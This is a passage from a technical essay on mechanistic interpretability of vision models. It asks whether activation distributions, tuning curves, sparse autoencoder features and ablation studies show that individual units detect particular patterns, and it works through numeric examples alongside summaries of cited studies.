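Suppose a curve detector's activation depends only on how far a drawn curve is from the preferred orientation:

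a = exp(−d² / (2 × 20²))

where d is the difference in degrees. This is a bell-shaped tuning curve, like those the researchers measured, with an invented width of 20 degrees. If someone shows the unit the same clear curve at every orientation equally often, 76 per cent of the activations are below 0.1 and 5 per cent are above 0.9, but only 2 per cent lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The activations have two modes because the bell is flat at the top, so a range of orientations near the preferred one all give almost the maximum activation.

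Curves in photographs also vary in clarity, radius and completeness, which spreads out the upper mode. The same unit, with the same weights, could therefore have two modes on one set of images and only one on another, so the number of modes cannot be used to decide whether a unit is a detector.

The hand-labelled images also can't show how many peaks the unit's activation distribution has. They were sampled in equal numbers from each activation range, so a histogram of their activations would be roughly flat whatever the shape of the full distribution.

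### What lies at the low end

The lowest pre-activations of 3b:379 came from opposing curves. Its pre-activations therefore run from curves at a very different orientation, through images with no curve, to curves at the preferred orientation, so "absent" would be a poor label for the low end. ReLU removes the distinction between opposing curves and plain backgrounds by giving both an activation of zero.

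Low responses can also be meaningful in the brain's neurons. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, recorded from neurons in macaque V4 and described their responses to natural images as "two-tailed". A two-tailed distribution can have one peak in the middle, with a few images that strongly raise the response and a few that strongly lower it, so it need not be bimodal.

The difference was measured by skewness, which is near 0 for a symmetrical distribution and higher when only the upper tail is long. The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of a ResNet-50 after ReLU, and 4.43 for a late layer.

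ReLU alone could produce much of this gap. Pre-activations that follow N(0, 1) have a skewness of 0, which ReLU raises to 1.6. A unit like 3b:379, with 89 per cent zeros and an exponential tail, would have a skewness of about 6.2, even though its pre-activations distinguish opposing curves from other images. A fair comparison of what units and neurons respond to has to include pre-activations.

Gondur and colleagues did make such a comparison, using models trained to predict the V4 neurons' responses. An object classifier needed about 2.5 times as many of these model neurons when it received only the responses above a threshold as when it received the full responses. For the pre-activations of ResNet-50 units, the factor was 1.6. The low end of a unit's range thus carries some information about objects, but less than the low end of a V4 neuron's range.

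They also tested the low end on real neurons, using their models to select from 500,000 images the ten that should suppress each neuron most. The typical response to these images was at about the 5th percentile of responses to random photographs. The images reduced firing below its level during a blank grey screen, so a lack of visible content cannot explain the effect.

The images at the two ends of a V4 neuron's response range are usually not opposites in the way that two orientations are. Gondur and colleagues found that neurons with similar preferred images tended to have different suppressing images, almost as if the two were paired at random. It is therefore hard to predict what lowers a neuron's response from what raises it. For 3b:379, by contrast, the images at both ends involve curves and differ mainly in orientation.

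*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Franke et al., 2026) reports a similar two-sided selectivity in V1 and V4 of macaques and in the visual cortex of mice. Neurons ranged continuously from those that were silent for most images to those with a high resting rate that images could raise or lower. In neurons with a high resting rate, responses changed gradually between the lowest and the highest. An image's similarity to a V4 neuron's most and least activating images explained 23 per cent of the variation in its predicted response on average, so those images are far from a complete description of the neuron's selectivity.

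One peer reviewer of this study pointed out that the models predicted only about half of the V4 neurons well enough to include, and that earlier work had already shown suppression by particular kinds of image. Franke and colleagues replied that the excluded neurons were probably harder to model because V4 responds to more complex features. They also argued that they had found a broader principle, that neurons in an area draw both their preferred and their suppressing features from a shared set.

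The images at the low end of a neuron's activations can also be hard to describe. For V1 neurons, *Letting the neural code speak* found that images generated from descriptions of suppressing content pushed 57 per cent of the non-sparse neurons below the 5th percentile, compared with 24 per cent for unrelated images. Descriptions of activating content worked for 96 per cent. The suppressing images may still share features that language describes poorly, such as exact orientations and fine spacing. These figures come from models of the neurons rather than new recordings.

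### Curve detectors without a unit

The ten curve units of mixed3b leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton looked for the missing detectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Here x is the list of unit activations at one position, b is a constant list, each d is a feature's fixed combination of units, and each f is that feature's strength. The autoencoder had eight features for every unit in the part of the layer that Gorton studied.

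Some of the features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at orientations that no single unit covered. A detector can therefore be a combination of units, and plots of each unit's activations might not show it at all.

The same method also separated unit 3b:359, which had seemed polysemantic and responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton trained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on active features, the combined feature became weaker and the separate ones stronger, which suggests that the combined feature was an imperfection of the method. Gorton presents these results as early examples rather than a systematic survey.

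*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the units and Gorton's features as fragments of a single representation of orientation. Its method gives each feature a block of several dimensions instead of a single dimension. One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, and its activity followed a closed loop as the curve rotated through 360 degrees.

The researchers split this loop into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in a full turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, or 89 per cent in total. Any closed loop can be split into harmonics, so the evidence is the share of the variance that the first few account for. Fel, Kowal and Byun use the second harmonic, which has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, to explain why some families of curve units respond at two opposite orientations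 (*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*).

A block represents how strongly a curve is present separately from which way it faces, while a single unit combines the two in one activation. With the bell-shaped tuning above, a unit has an activation of 0.46 for a clear curve 25 degrees from its preferred orientation, and the same activation for a faint curve, 46 per cent as strong, at its preferred orientation. A second unit can distinguish the two curves. If its preferred orientation is 36 degrees from the first unit's, on the same side as the clear curve, its activation is 0.86 for the clear curve and 0.09 for the faint one.

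## Whether weaker activations mean less of the same pattern

Researchers usually name a unit after the images that activate it most strongly. If the unit works like a switch, the name should fit every image in its upper mode, and a weaker activation should mean only that the pattern is smaller, fainter or partly hidden. Unit 3b:379 comes close to this, since most of its weak responses came from imperfect curves. In other units, medium activations come from a different pattern, and the two kinds of unit cannot be told apart from the shape of the activation distribution.

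### Predicting which image activates a unit more

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* measures how much people learn about a unit from its most extreme images. In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that activated a unit most strongly and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new photographs activated it more. The study covered 767 units from nine models, and about 30 people judged each unit.

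At first, the two new photographs also came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Someone who knew the answer in 60 per cent of trials and guessed in the rest would score 80 per cent. Scores were lower when generated images replaced the 18 example photographs.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the task harder for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other with CLIP's method. The examples stayed the same, but of the two new photographs, the one that activated the unit more strongly now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the other came from the corresponding low percentile. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the other two. With generated examples, it was close to chance even at the 99th.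 The units people understood best at the extremes were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder versions.

Some of this fall would occur even if weaker activations always meant less of the same pattern, because the two photographs are then more alike. Suppose that a unit's activations follow N(0, 1), and that a person's estimate of each photograph's activation has a Gaussian error with standard deviation s. The chance of choosing correctly is

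accuracy = Φ(d / (s√2))

where d is the difference between the two activations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian below z. In the easy version, the new photographs ranked just below the 180 most extreme of ImageNet's 1.3 million, about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean on each side. An s of about 6.1 gives 80 per cent accuracy there. With the same s, accuracy would be 71 per cent at the 99th percentile, 65 per cent at the 95th and 60 per cent at the 85th.

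The fall is therefore good evidence that people cannot predict much of a unit's range from its extremes, but weaker evidence that the pattern changes. A test for a change of pattern should keep the difference in activation constant. For example, it could compare accuracy for photographs with activations of 6 and 4 to accuracy for those with activations of 4 and 2.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the task's human participants with a program that compares the new photographs with the examples using a measure of visual similarity. The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, and they applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. But the new photographs again came only from the extremes of each unit's activations, so a high score does not show that anyone could predict the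 unit's medium activations.

### One mode can hold two patterns

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used their plots of 15 GoogLeNet units to defend the harder task, arguing that images from a single mode should reflect similar behaviour.

An invented unit shows why this inference is unsafe. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of photographs show snow and give activations that follow N(4, 1), 5 per cent show dogs and follow N(2, 1), and the rest show neither and follow N(0, 1). The combined density has one mode, at about zero, and falls steadily above it. The content of the photographs nevertheless changes along the way:

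| Where the photographs come from | Activation | Snow | Dogs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the top 180 of 1.3 million | 5.9 | 97% | 3% | under 1% |
| 99th percentile | 3.2 | 11% | 73% | 16% |
| 95th percentile | 2.0 | under 1% | 29% | 71% |
| 85th percentile | 1.2 | under 1% | 8% | 92% |

Someone who studied the nine photographs that activate the neuron most strongly would learn to look for snow. At the 99th percentile, most of the photographs would show dogs, so looking for snow would be nearly useless. A KDE or a dip test would not reveal this change, because the distribution has only one mode.

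The harder task is still fair because it was meant to test whether people understand a unit's behaviour beyond its extremes. If a unit responds strongly to snow and moderately to dogs, people who know only about the snow do not understand the unit and should get a low score.

ResNet-50 has a unit much like the invented one. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) divided the range between zero and each unit's highest activation into eight equal intervals and counted the images of each class in each interval. The strongest activations of neuron 136 came from snow and skiing, and lower ones from dogs and similar animals, so the name "snow" would miss one of its two main patterns. Neuron 140 responded to birds over most of its range, so "bird" would be a reasonable name, although different kinds of bird activated it at different levels. The highest intervals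 contain far fewer images than the others, so the class shares in them are less certain.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest images

Strong activations could still be the only ones that matter if weaker ones barely affect the network's output. To check this, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on accuracy and loss for each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they expressed each effect as a fraction of its total over the whole set, then averaged the two. They then ranked the images by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of the effects, whether helpful or harmful.

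| Images with the highest activations | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 14% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 39% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 85% |

An image in the top 100 has about 7.6 times as much effect as the average image, but these images are so few that they account for only 1.5 per cent of the total effect. The top 15 or 20 images, on which many naming methods base their descriptions, account for even less.

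These figures do not show that medium activations carry a recognisable pattern. The measure leaves out the direction of each effect, so small random changes in the loss add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose removing a unit changes the loss by 1 for each of 100 images and by +0.01 or −0.01, at random, for each of the other 49,900. The 100 images then account for only 17 per cent of the summed changes, and the rest is noise. The measurements do rule out the idea that a unit affects the output only when its activation is unusually high.

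### Units as weighted sums of patterns

Instead of giving each unit a single name, Oikarinen and Weng predict its activation for an image x from several patterns at once:

s(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + ...

Each P is the estimated probability that a pattern is in the image, and each w is that pattern's weight for the unit. The invented unit has weights of 4 for snow and 2 for dogs. Its predicted activation is about 2 for a photograph that almost certainly shows a dog and no snow, and also for one with no dog and a 0.5 probability of snow. If a photograph of a sled team has probabilities of 0.9 for snow and 0.95 for dogs, the prediction is 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.95 = 5.5.

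The same formula can describe a unit whose weaker activations come from a broader version of the same pattern. With weights of 3 for "dog" and 2 for "pet", a pet dog gives 5, a pet cat gives 2 and a lorry gives 0. The name "dog" fits this unit's highest activations, but other pets produce intermediate ones.

The invented unit also shows that a unit's name can leave much of its activation unexplained. Across all photographs, the presence of snow has a correlation of only 0.24 with the activation. The correlation for dogs is higher, at 0.38, because dogs are ten times as common as snow, although a dog raises the activation only half as much. Combining both patterns with the right weights raises the correlation to 0.46. The remaining variation is noise in this example, but in a real unit it could come from patterns that nobody has listed.

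Oikarinen and Weng used 70 per cent of the validation images to find the patterns and weights for a real unit. They estimated the probabilities either from class labels or with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores how well words fit an image. A first calculation gave most patterns a weight of zero. A search then added patterns one at a time, up to ten, and stopped when no addition raised the correlation on a separate tenth of the images by more than 0.02. The SigLIP version used an average of 4.7 patterns per unit in the last block of ResNet-50.

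A different SigLIP model then estimated the patterns in the remaining 10,000 images, which had not been used to choose or weight the patterns. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.38, which corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variance. The average was 0.19 for labels from CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for labels from Network Dissection, and 0.09 for descriptions from MILAN, a network that describes a unit from its 15 strongest images.

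The older methods were at a disadvantage here because they describe only the strongest activations, while the new method fits its weighted sums to the whole range. The older methods' low scores do not show that their labels are wrong for the strongest images. The new method also benefited from using related models to choose and test the patterns. With CLIP as the tester, its average score fell to 0.30, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect.

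A second test replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A score of 1 means the loss did not change, and 0 means it changed as much as it does when the unit is given its average activation for every image. The weighted sums scored 0.07, so they avoided only 7 per cent of that change. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the patterns, the tester or the units could be responsible for the low score, and think many units have no short explanation.

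Some units in a vision transformer were exceptions, with correlations above 0.9, and one of the examples needed only a single pattern. For such a unit, weaker activations probably mean less of the same pattern, or less certainty that it is there.

### A separate label for each range

Another approach is to label each part of a unit's activation range separately. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used k-means, which groups similar values, to split each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three labels, such as "cat and white, or dog", that best overlapped with the activated areas. They measured overlap by IoU, as in Network Dissection.

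K-means, like the grouping step in PURE, returns as many groups as the researchers request, so the five ranges are not evidence of five modes.

In the last layer of a ResNet-18 with ReLU, the lowest activation range usually had an uninformative label such as "black or blue or grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kinds of label in every range of untrained networks, so they treat them as defaults that the search returns when activations match no particular pattern. Of 128 randomly chosen units, 93 per cent had default labels in the lowest range, 37 per cent in the second, and almost none in the upper three.

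IoU was nevertheless higher for low ranges, averaging 0.27 for the lowest range and 0.09 for the highest. This is largely because both the low activations and the default labels cover large areas. Two unrelated areas that each cover half the pixels have an IoU of 0.33 by chance. Comparing IoU across ranges is therefore a poor way to tell which range a unit's name fits best.

In activation ranges above those with default labels, La Rosa and colleagues often found "progressive specialisation", where lower activations match general things such as buildings or sky and higher ones match more specific objects. Neuron 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Medium activations often came from the area around the object that produced the strongest ones. A label based on the strongest activations is then too narrow for the medium ones, but the patterns are related.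 Neuron 368, by contrast, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 per cent of the 128 units to be polysemantic over the full range of activations, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the figure at 31 per cent, considering only the highest activations. Part of this difference comes from checking more labels. If each of five ranges independently had a 31 per cent chance of mixing unrelated patterns, 84 per cent of units would mix them in at least one range. The other 15 per cent of units responded to related things at every level, which is closer to what a clean "on" state requires.

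The results differed for a DenseNet layer without ReLU. In the middle range of activations, 95 per cent of units had default labels, compared with only 5 per cent at either end. Activations near zero were therefore uninformative, while strongly negative activations usually matched some pattern. As the activation of one of these units falls from its maximum, one pattern weakens, then no particular pattern is present, and then another pattern strengthens.

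The strongest images also cover only half of the response range of many monkey neurons in *Letting the neural code speak*. Before selecting images for these neurons, the researchers equalised the contrast within the area each neuron responds to. Otherwise, a low-contrast photograph of the right pattern could produce a weak response and look like evidence for a different pattern.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced hand-labelled images with a model that can mark any named thing in a photograph. For 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, they compared the labels this produced with those based on human annotations. The two sets shared 86 per cent of their labels in the lowest activation range but only 56 per cent in the highest. Much of the agreement in the lowest range comes from default labels. In the highest range,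 the labels sometimes differed only in wording, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same object. In other cases, the images shared a visual pattern that was missing from the list of possible labels. The label from a unit's strongest images can therefore depend on that list, even before anyone applies the label to weaker images.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that the kinds of images that activate a unit in CLIP can change across the unit's activation range. The paper covers units that respond to people, regions and emotions in several forms, including photographs and written words. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to plot how the probability of each kind of image changed with a unit's activation. Some units had a "distinct regime change between medium and strong activations". Negative pre-activations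 were often interpretable too. Because a regime change is a change in what the images show, it can occur where the activation density has no dip.

### Ranges and separability in language models

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, more explicitly gives each pattern its own range of activations. In this study, a neuron is one number in a model's internal state, and the patterns are labels for whole texts, such as "sports" or "business" for news articles. For each label, a neuron's activations followed a roughly Gaussian distribution. The distributions for different labels often had different centres and limited overlap in the neurons that responded most strongly to a label, but they overlapped heavily in less responsive neurons.

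A few example texts for one neuron suggest that the content changes with activation strength. Activations typical of technology articles came from texts about microprocessors. Technology articles with higher activations tended to involve business matters such as subscription plans, and those with lower ones mentioned sports or world affairs, so a higher activation did not simply mean more technology.

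The evidence that each hump is a single Gaussian is weaker than it looks. Haider and colleagues counted a distribution as practically normal if its cumulative curve never differed by more than 0.1 from that of a Gaussian with the same mean and spread. An equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) has two clear modes but still passes this test, with a maximum gap of 0.099. Their kurtosis figures are more convincing, with averages between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a Gaussian and 1.7 for the mixture.

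They also tested whether the ranges could be used to remove one label's influence without affecting the others. The first method set half the neurons in a layer of GPT-2 to zero. The second set each of those neurons to zero only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target label. On news articles, accuracy for the target label fell by 87 percentage points with the first method and 85 with the second. Accuracy for the other labels fell by 16 points with the first and 6 with the second. In Llama-3.2-3B, another language model, accuracy for the other labels still fell by 48 points with the second method, compared with 66 with the first. The ranges therefore overlap a good deal, at least across the large sets of neurons in these tests.

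Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure this overlap with a concept separability score. For k labels, it is

score = √( (H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k )

where fᵢ is the distribution of a neuron's activations for label i, M is the average of these k distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If the labels are equally common, the square of the score is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the activation removes.

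Suppose a neuron has only low, medium and high activations. Dog images are split evenly between low and medium activations, and snow images between medium and high. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. Their average is a quarter low, half medium and a quarter high, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The score is √(1.5 − 1), or 0.71, and the activation removes half of the uncertainty about the label, because low and high activations identify the label but medium ones give no information about it.

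In the language model Gemma-2-2B, ordinary neurons had average scores of 0.31 to 0.41 across five datasets, while features from sparse autoencoders averaged 0.43 to 0.71. Some of the difference may come from a rule that automatically assigns a score of 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to one label, since sparse features are more likely to meet that condition.

Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that a neuron with clearly separate activation ranges for several labels might still count as having a single meaning. This uses the term loosely. A neuron that responded to dogs with mid-range activations and to snow with its highest ones would score well, and someone who knew both ranges could interpret it, but it would still respond to two unrelated patterns.

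The score also does not depend on whether the combined distribution has two modes. Two labels whose activations follow N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) score about 0.70, although an equal mixture of the two distributions has only one peak. In an image classifier, a researcher could calculate the score from photographs labelled "snow", "dog" and "neither". A low score would show that the activation distinguishes these three labels poorly, but a high score could not rule out another pattern among the photographs labelled "neither".

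## Whether the network uses what a unit responds to

A unit can separate two kinds of image perfectly and still have no influence on the network's labels. Its activations show how it responds to images, but its effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights and the layers above. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call the response the unit's receptive field and the effect its projective field. An activation distribution describes only the receptive field, so it cannot establish the fourth premise, that the network uses the pattern.

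### One distribution, several possible effects

Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer has an activation of 10 for every photograph with a wheel and 0 for every other photograph. The output layer multiplies this activation by a weight and adds the result to the score for "bicycle":

score = w × activation + contributions of the other units

A wheel raises the bicycle score by 5 if the unit's weight for the bicycle class is 0.5, and lowers it by 5 if the weight is −0.5. If the unit's weight is zero for every class, deleting the unit would not change any label. The activation distribution has the same two peaks in all three cases.

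A unit can also be useless when its weights are not zero. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount c to every score has no effect:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If the wheel unit has a weight of 0.5 for all 1,000 classes, a wheel raises every score by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In earlier layers, a ReLU can block a unit's effect. If a unit in the next layer has a pre-activation of −30 without the wheel unit's contribution, adding 5 brings it to −25, and its output is zero either way. In another photograph, the same 5 might raise that unit's pre-activation from −2 to 3, which changes its output from zero to 3.

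### Ways to remove a unit

The usual test is ablation. Researchers replace a unit's activation with a value that does not depend on the image, leave the rest of the network alone, and measure how the output changes. The result depends partly on which value they choose.

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, on the assumption that zero is a neutral value for later layers. This is reasonable for a ReLU unit that outputs zero for most images, but less so for the invented wheel unit with humps at 1 and 7. Later layers normally receive a value of about 1 from that unit when a photograph has no wheels, so setting it to zero removes this constant input as well as the information about wheels. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason.

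Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this removes information that varies across the dataset but keeps what is constant. It assumes the average is a typical value for the unit, which is often false if the distribution has two modes. If 85 per cent of photographs are in the hump at 1 and the rest are in the hump at 7, the mean is 1.9. If the humps are equally large, the mean is 4, at the bottom of the valley between them.

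Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen image. The new value is always one the unit can have, though it may not fit with the activations of the other units. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead proposes using the constant that harms the network's performance least.

Morcos and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that mean ablation hurt performance more. A likely reason is that zero is a common activation after a ReLU. If a unit's activation is 0 for 90 per cent of images and 10 for the rest, zero ablation changes it for only a tenth of the images. Mean ablation sets it to 1, which changes it for all of them.

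### Ski resorts without snow

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in its last convolutional layer responded to aeroplanes, although the network was not given labels for aeroplanes in training. They took the unit's highest activation in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs of aeroplanes and 1,000 of other things, and plotted a kernel density estimate for each group. A threshold of 23.4 separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 85.6 per cent.

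Such a plot supports the third premise. However, only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so most of the unit's detections across all the classes would probably be false alarms. The plot also cannot show whether the unit helps the network recognise an airfield.

To find out what the network uses, Bau and colleagues set units in this layer to zero, without any retraining. They first removed each of the 512 units separately and ranked them by how much this reduced the network's ability to distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new photographs:

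| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Feucht and Bau report that removing the snow unit alone lowered accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10 percentage points. They ranked the units by effect, not by name, so the procedure did not guarantee that the top four would match things found at ski resorts. This is good evidence that the network uses these units to recognise ski resorts.

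The 20 units also matter for other scenes. If every scene has the same number of test photographs, a fall of 0.7 points in overall accuracy adds up to a net loss of about 256 points across the 365 scenes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so most of the net loss must come from other scenes.

The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy for that scene to an average of 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by 3.6 points. Units that ranked among the four most important for many scenes also matched labelled patterns better than units that ranked there for one scene or none. A snow or tree detector, for example, could be useful for many scenes.

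### Why selective units can look unimportant

Morcos and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion two years earlier. They removed units one at a time from three networks and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, which is based on the difference between its mean activation for one class and for the others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

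In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with other networks and also measured the loss of accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit responded to wheels, and wheels are an important part of the three classes whose accuracy fell most when it was removed.

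The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. If all C classes have the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + ... + d_C) / C

For the bed unit, an overall drop of 0.2 points across 365 scenes means the drops for individual scenes add up to about 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these, and the other 363 scenes lose an average of about 0.1 points each.

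Averaging can therefore reverse the ranking of two units. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy on one scene class by 40 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points without A and by 1 point without B, so B looks nine times as important. In the class that each unit affects most, however, removing A lowers accuracy 40 times as much as removing B. Zhou and colleagues found this tendency in the scene network, where removing units with higher class selectivity lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

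Looking only at the worst-affected class can mislead, because some class will do badly by chance. Suppose removing a unit changed 3 per cent of the network's answers at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 200 test photographs per scene, accuracy on the worst-affected of the 365 scenes would typically fall by about 4 percentage points. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the scene AlexNet, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one scene by over 10 points, so chance is not a good explanation for the results.

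Zhou and colleagues also ran a control with the same random rotation used for Network Dissection. They rotated the layer's activations, set one of the new directions to zero, and rotated them back. This did less damage to the worst-affected classes than removing real units did. The information the network uses to recognize particular classes is therefore concentrated to some extent in individual units.

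In a further test, they tried to predict which scene's recognition would decline most if a unit was removed, using only how well the unit matched each of about 1,200 labelled patterns. They fitted the prediction on three networks and tested it on two others, where it picked the right scene out of 365 for 39 per cent of units. So what a unit responds to is a useful but incomplete guide to what the network uses it for.

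Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found evidence that a unit can help one class while harming others. They picked 597 selective AlexNet units whose removal slightly improved overall performance. Removing such a unit typically made performance worse for its preferred class and better for the rest. The improvement for the rest is largely a result of how they picked the units, since the preferred class is only one of 1,000 and has little effect on overall performance. The damage to the preferred class is more informative because the selection didn't require it.

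### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on the unit being there. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself by minimising

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean class selectivity

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

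With α at zero, a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57 per cent. Penalizing selectivity at α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60 per cent. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as at α = 0. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25 per cent at α = 5. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of about 20.

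Under the penalty, selectivity might move from single units to combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units that were most selective. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty grew, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. A later study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), found that class selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data.

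These experiments show that a network can classify well with much less class selectivity than it normally learns. An ordinary network may still depend on its selective units, even though it could have learned another way to classify. For example, removing the bed unit from the AlexNet lowered the network's accuracy on bedrooms.

A unit with low class selectivity can also be detecting a pattern. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for every image in 100 of them, because those images all contain some pattern, and 0 for every other image. Its mean activation is 1 for its top class and 99/199 for the others, so its selectivity is only 0.34. If the pattern appeared in every image of 150 classes, selectivity would be 0.14. The penalty discourages units that follow one class much more than it discourages units that respond to something many classes share. Morcos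 and colleagues had already noted that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features.

### High activity and large effects

The units most active for a class may not be the most important for recognising it. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They mapped each network, placing units with similar activations across the test images close together. The groups of units most active for a class differed from those most selective for it. Neither activity nor selectivity was enough to predict how much removing a unit would harm the network's performance.

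They also removed half of the units in a layer at random, and did this 100 times. In the first layer of the network for Japanese characters, this lowered accuracy by an average of 30.9 points for one class and 0.4 for another. The researchers suggest that such differences might arise because the network stores some classes more redundantly than others.

Melander and colleagues looked for a measure that would include both a unit's response and its effect. The simplest version applies PURE's formula to an output y of the network, with h as the unit's activation:

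contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

With an activation of 10 and a rate of −0.5, the contribution is −5. The unit is strongly active, but its activity lowers that output. An activation plot doesn't show whether the contribution is −5 or +5. For most of their analyses, the researchers used a more stable version of this calculation that averages the rate over several steps.

Researchers calculated how much each channel in a ResNet-50 contributed to the top class for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contributed together. For the class "black widow", removing the 2 per cent of channels that mattered most in two such groups greatly reduced accuracy for black widows and barely affected other classes. Across the ImageNet classes, they could disable a class by removing fewer channels when they chose the channels by contribution than by activation.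 This is direct evidence that activations leave out something that matters for the network's decisions.

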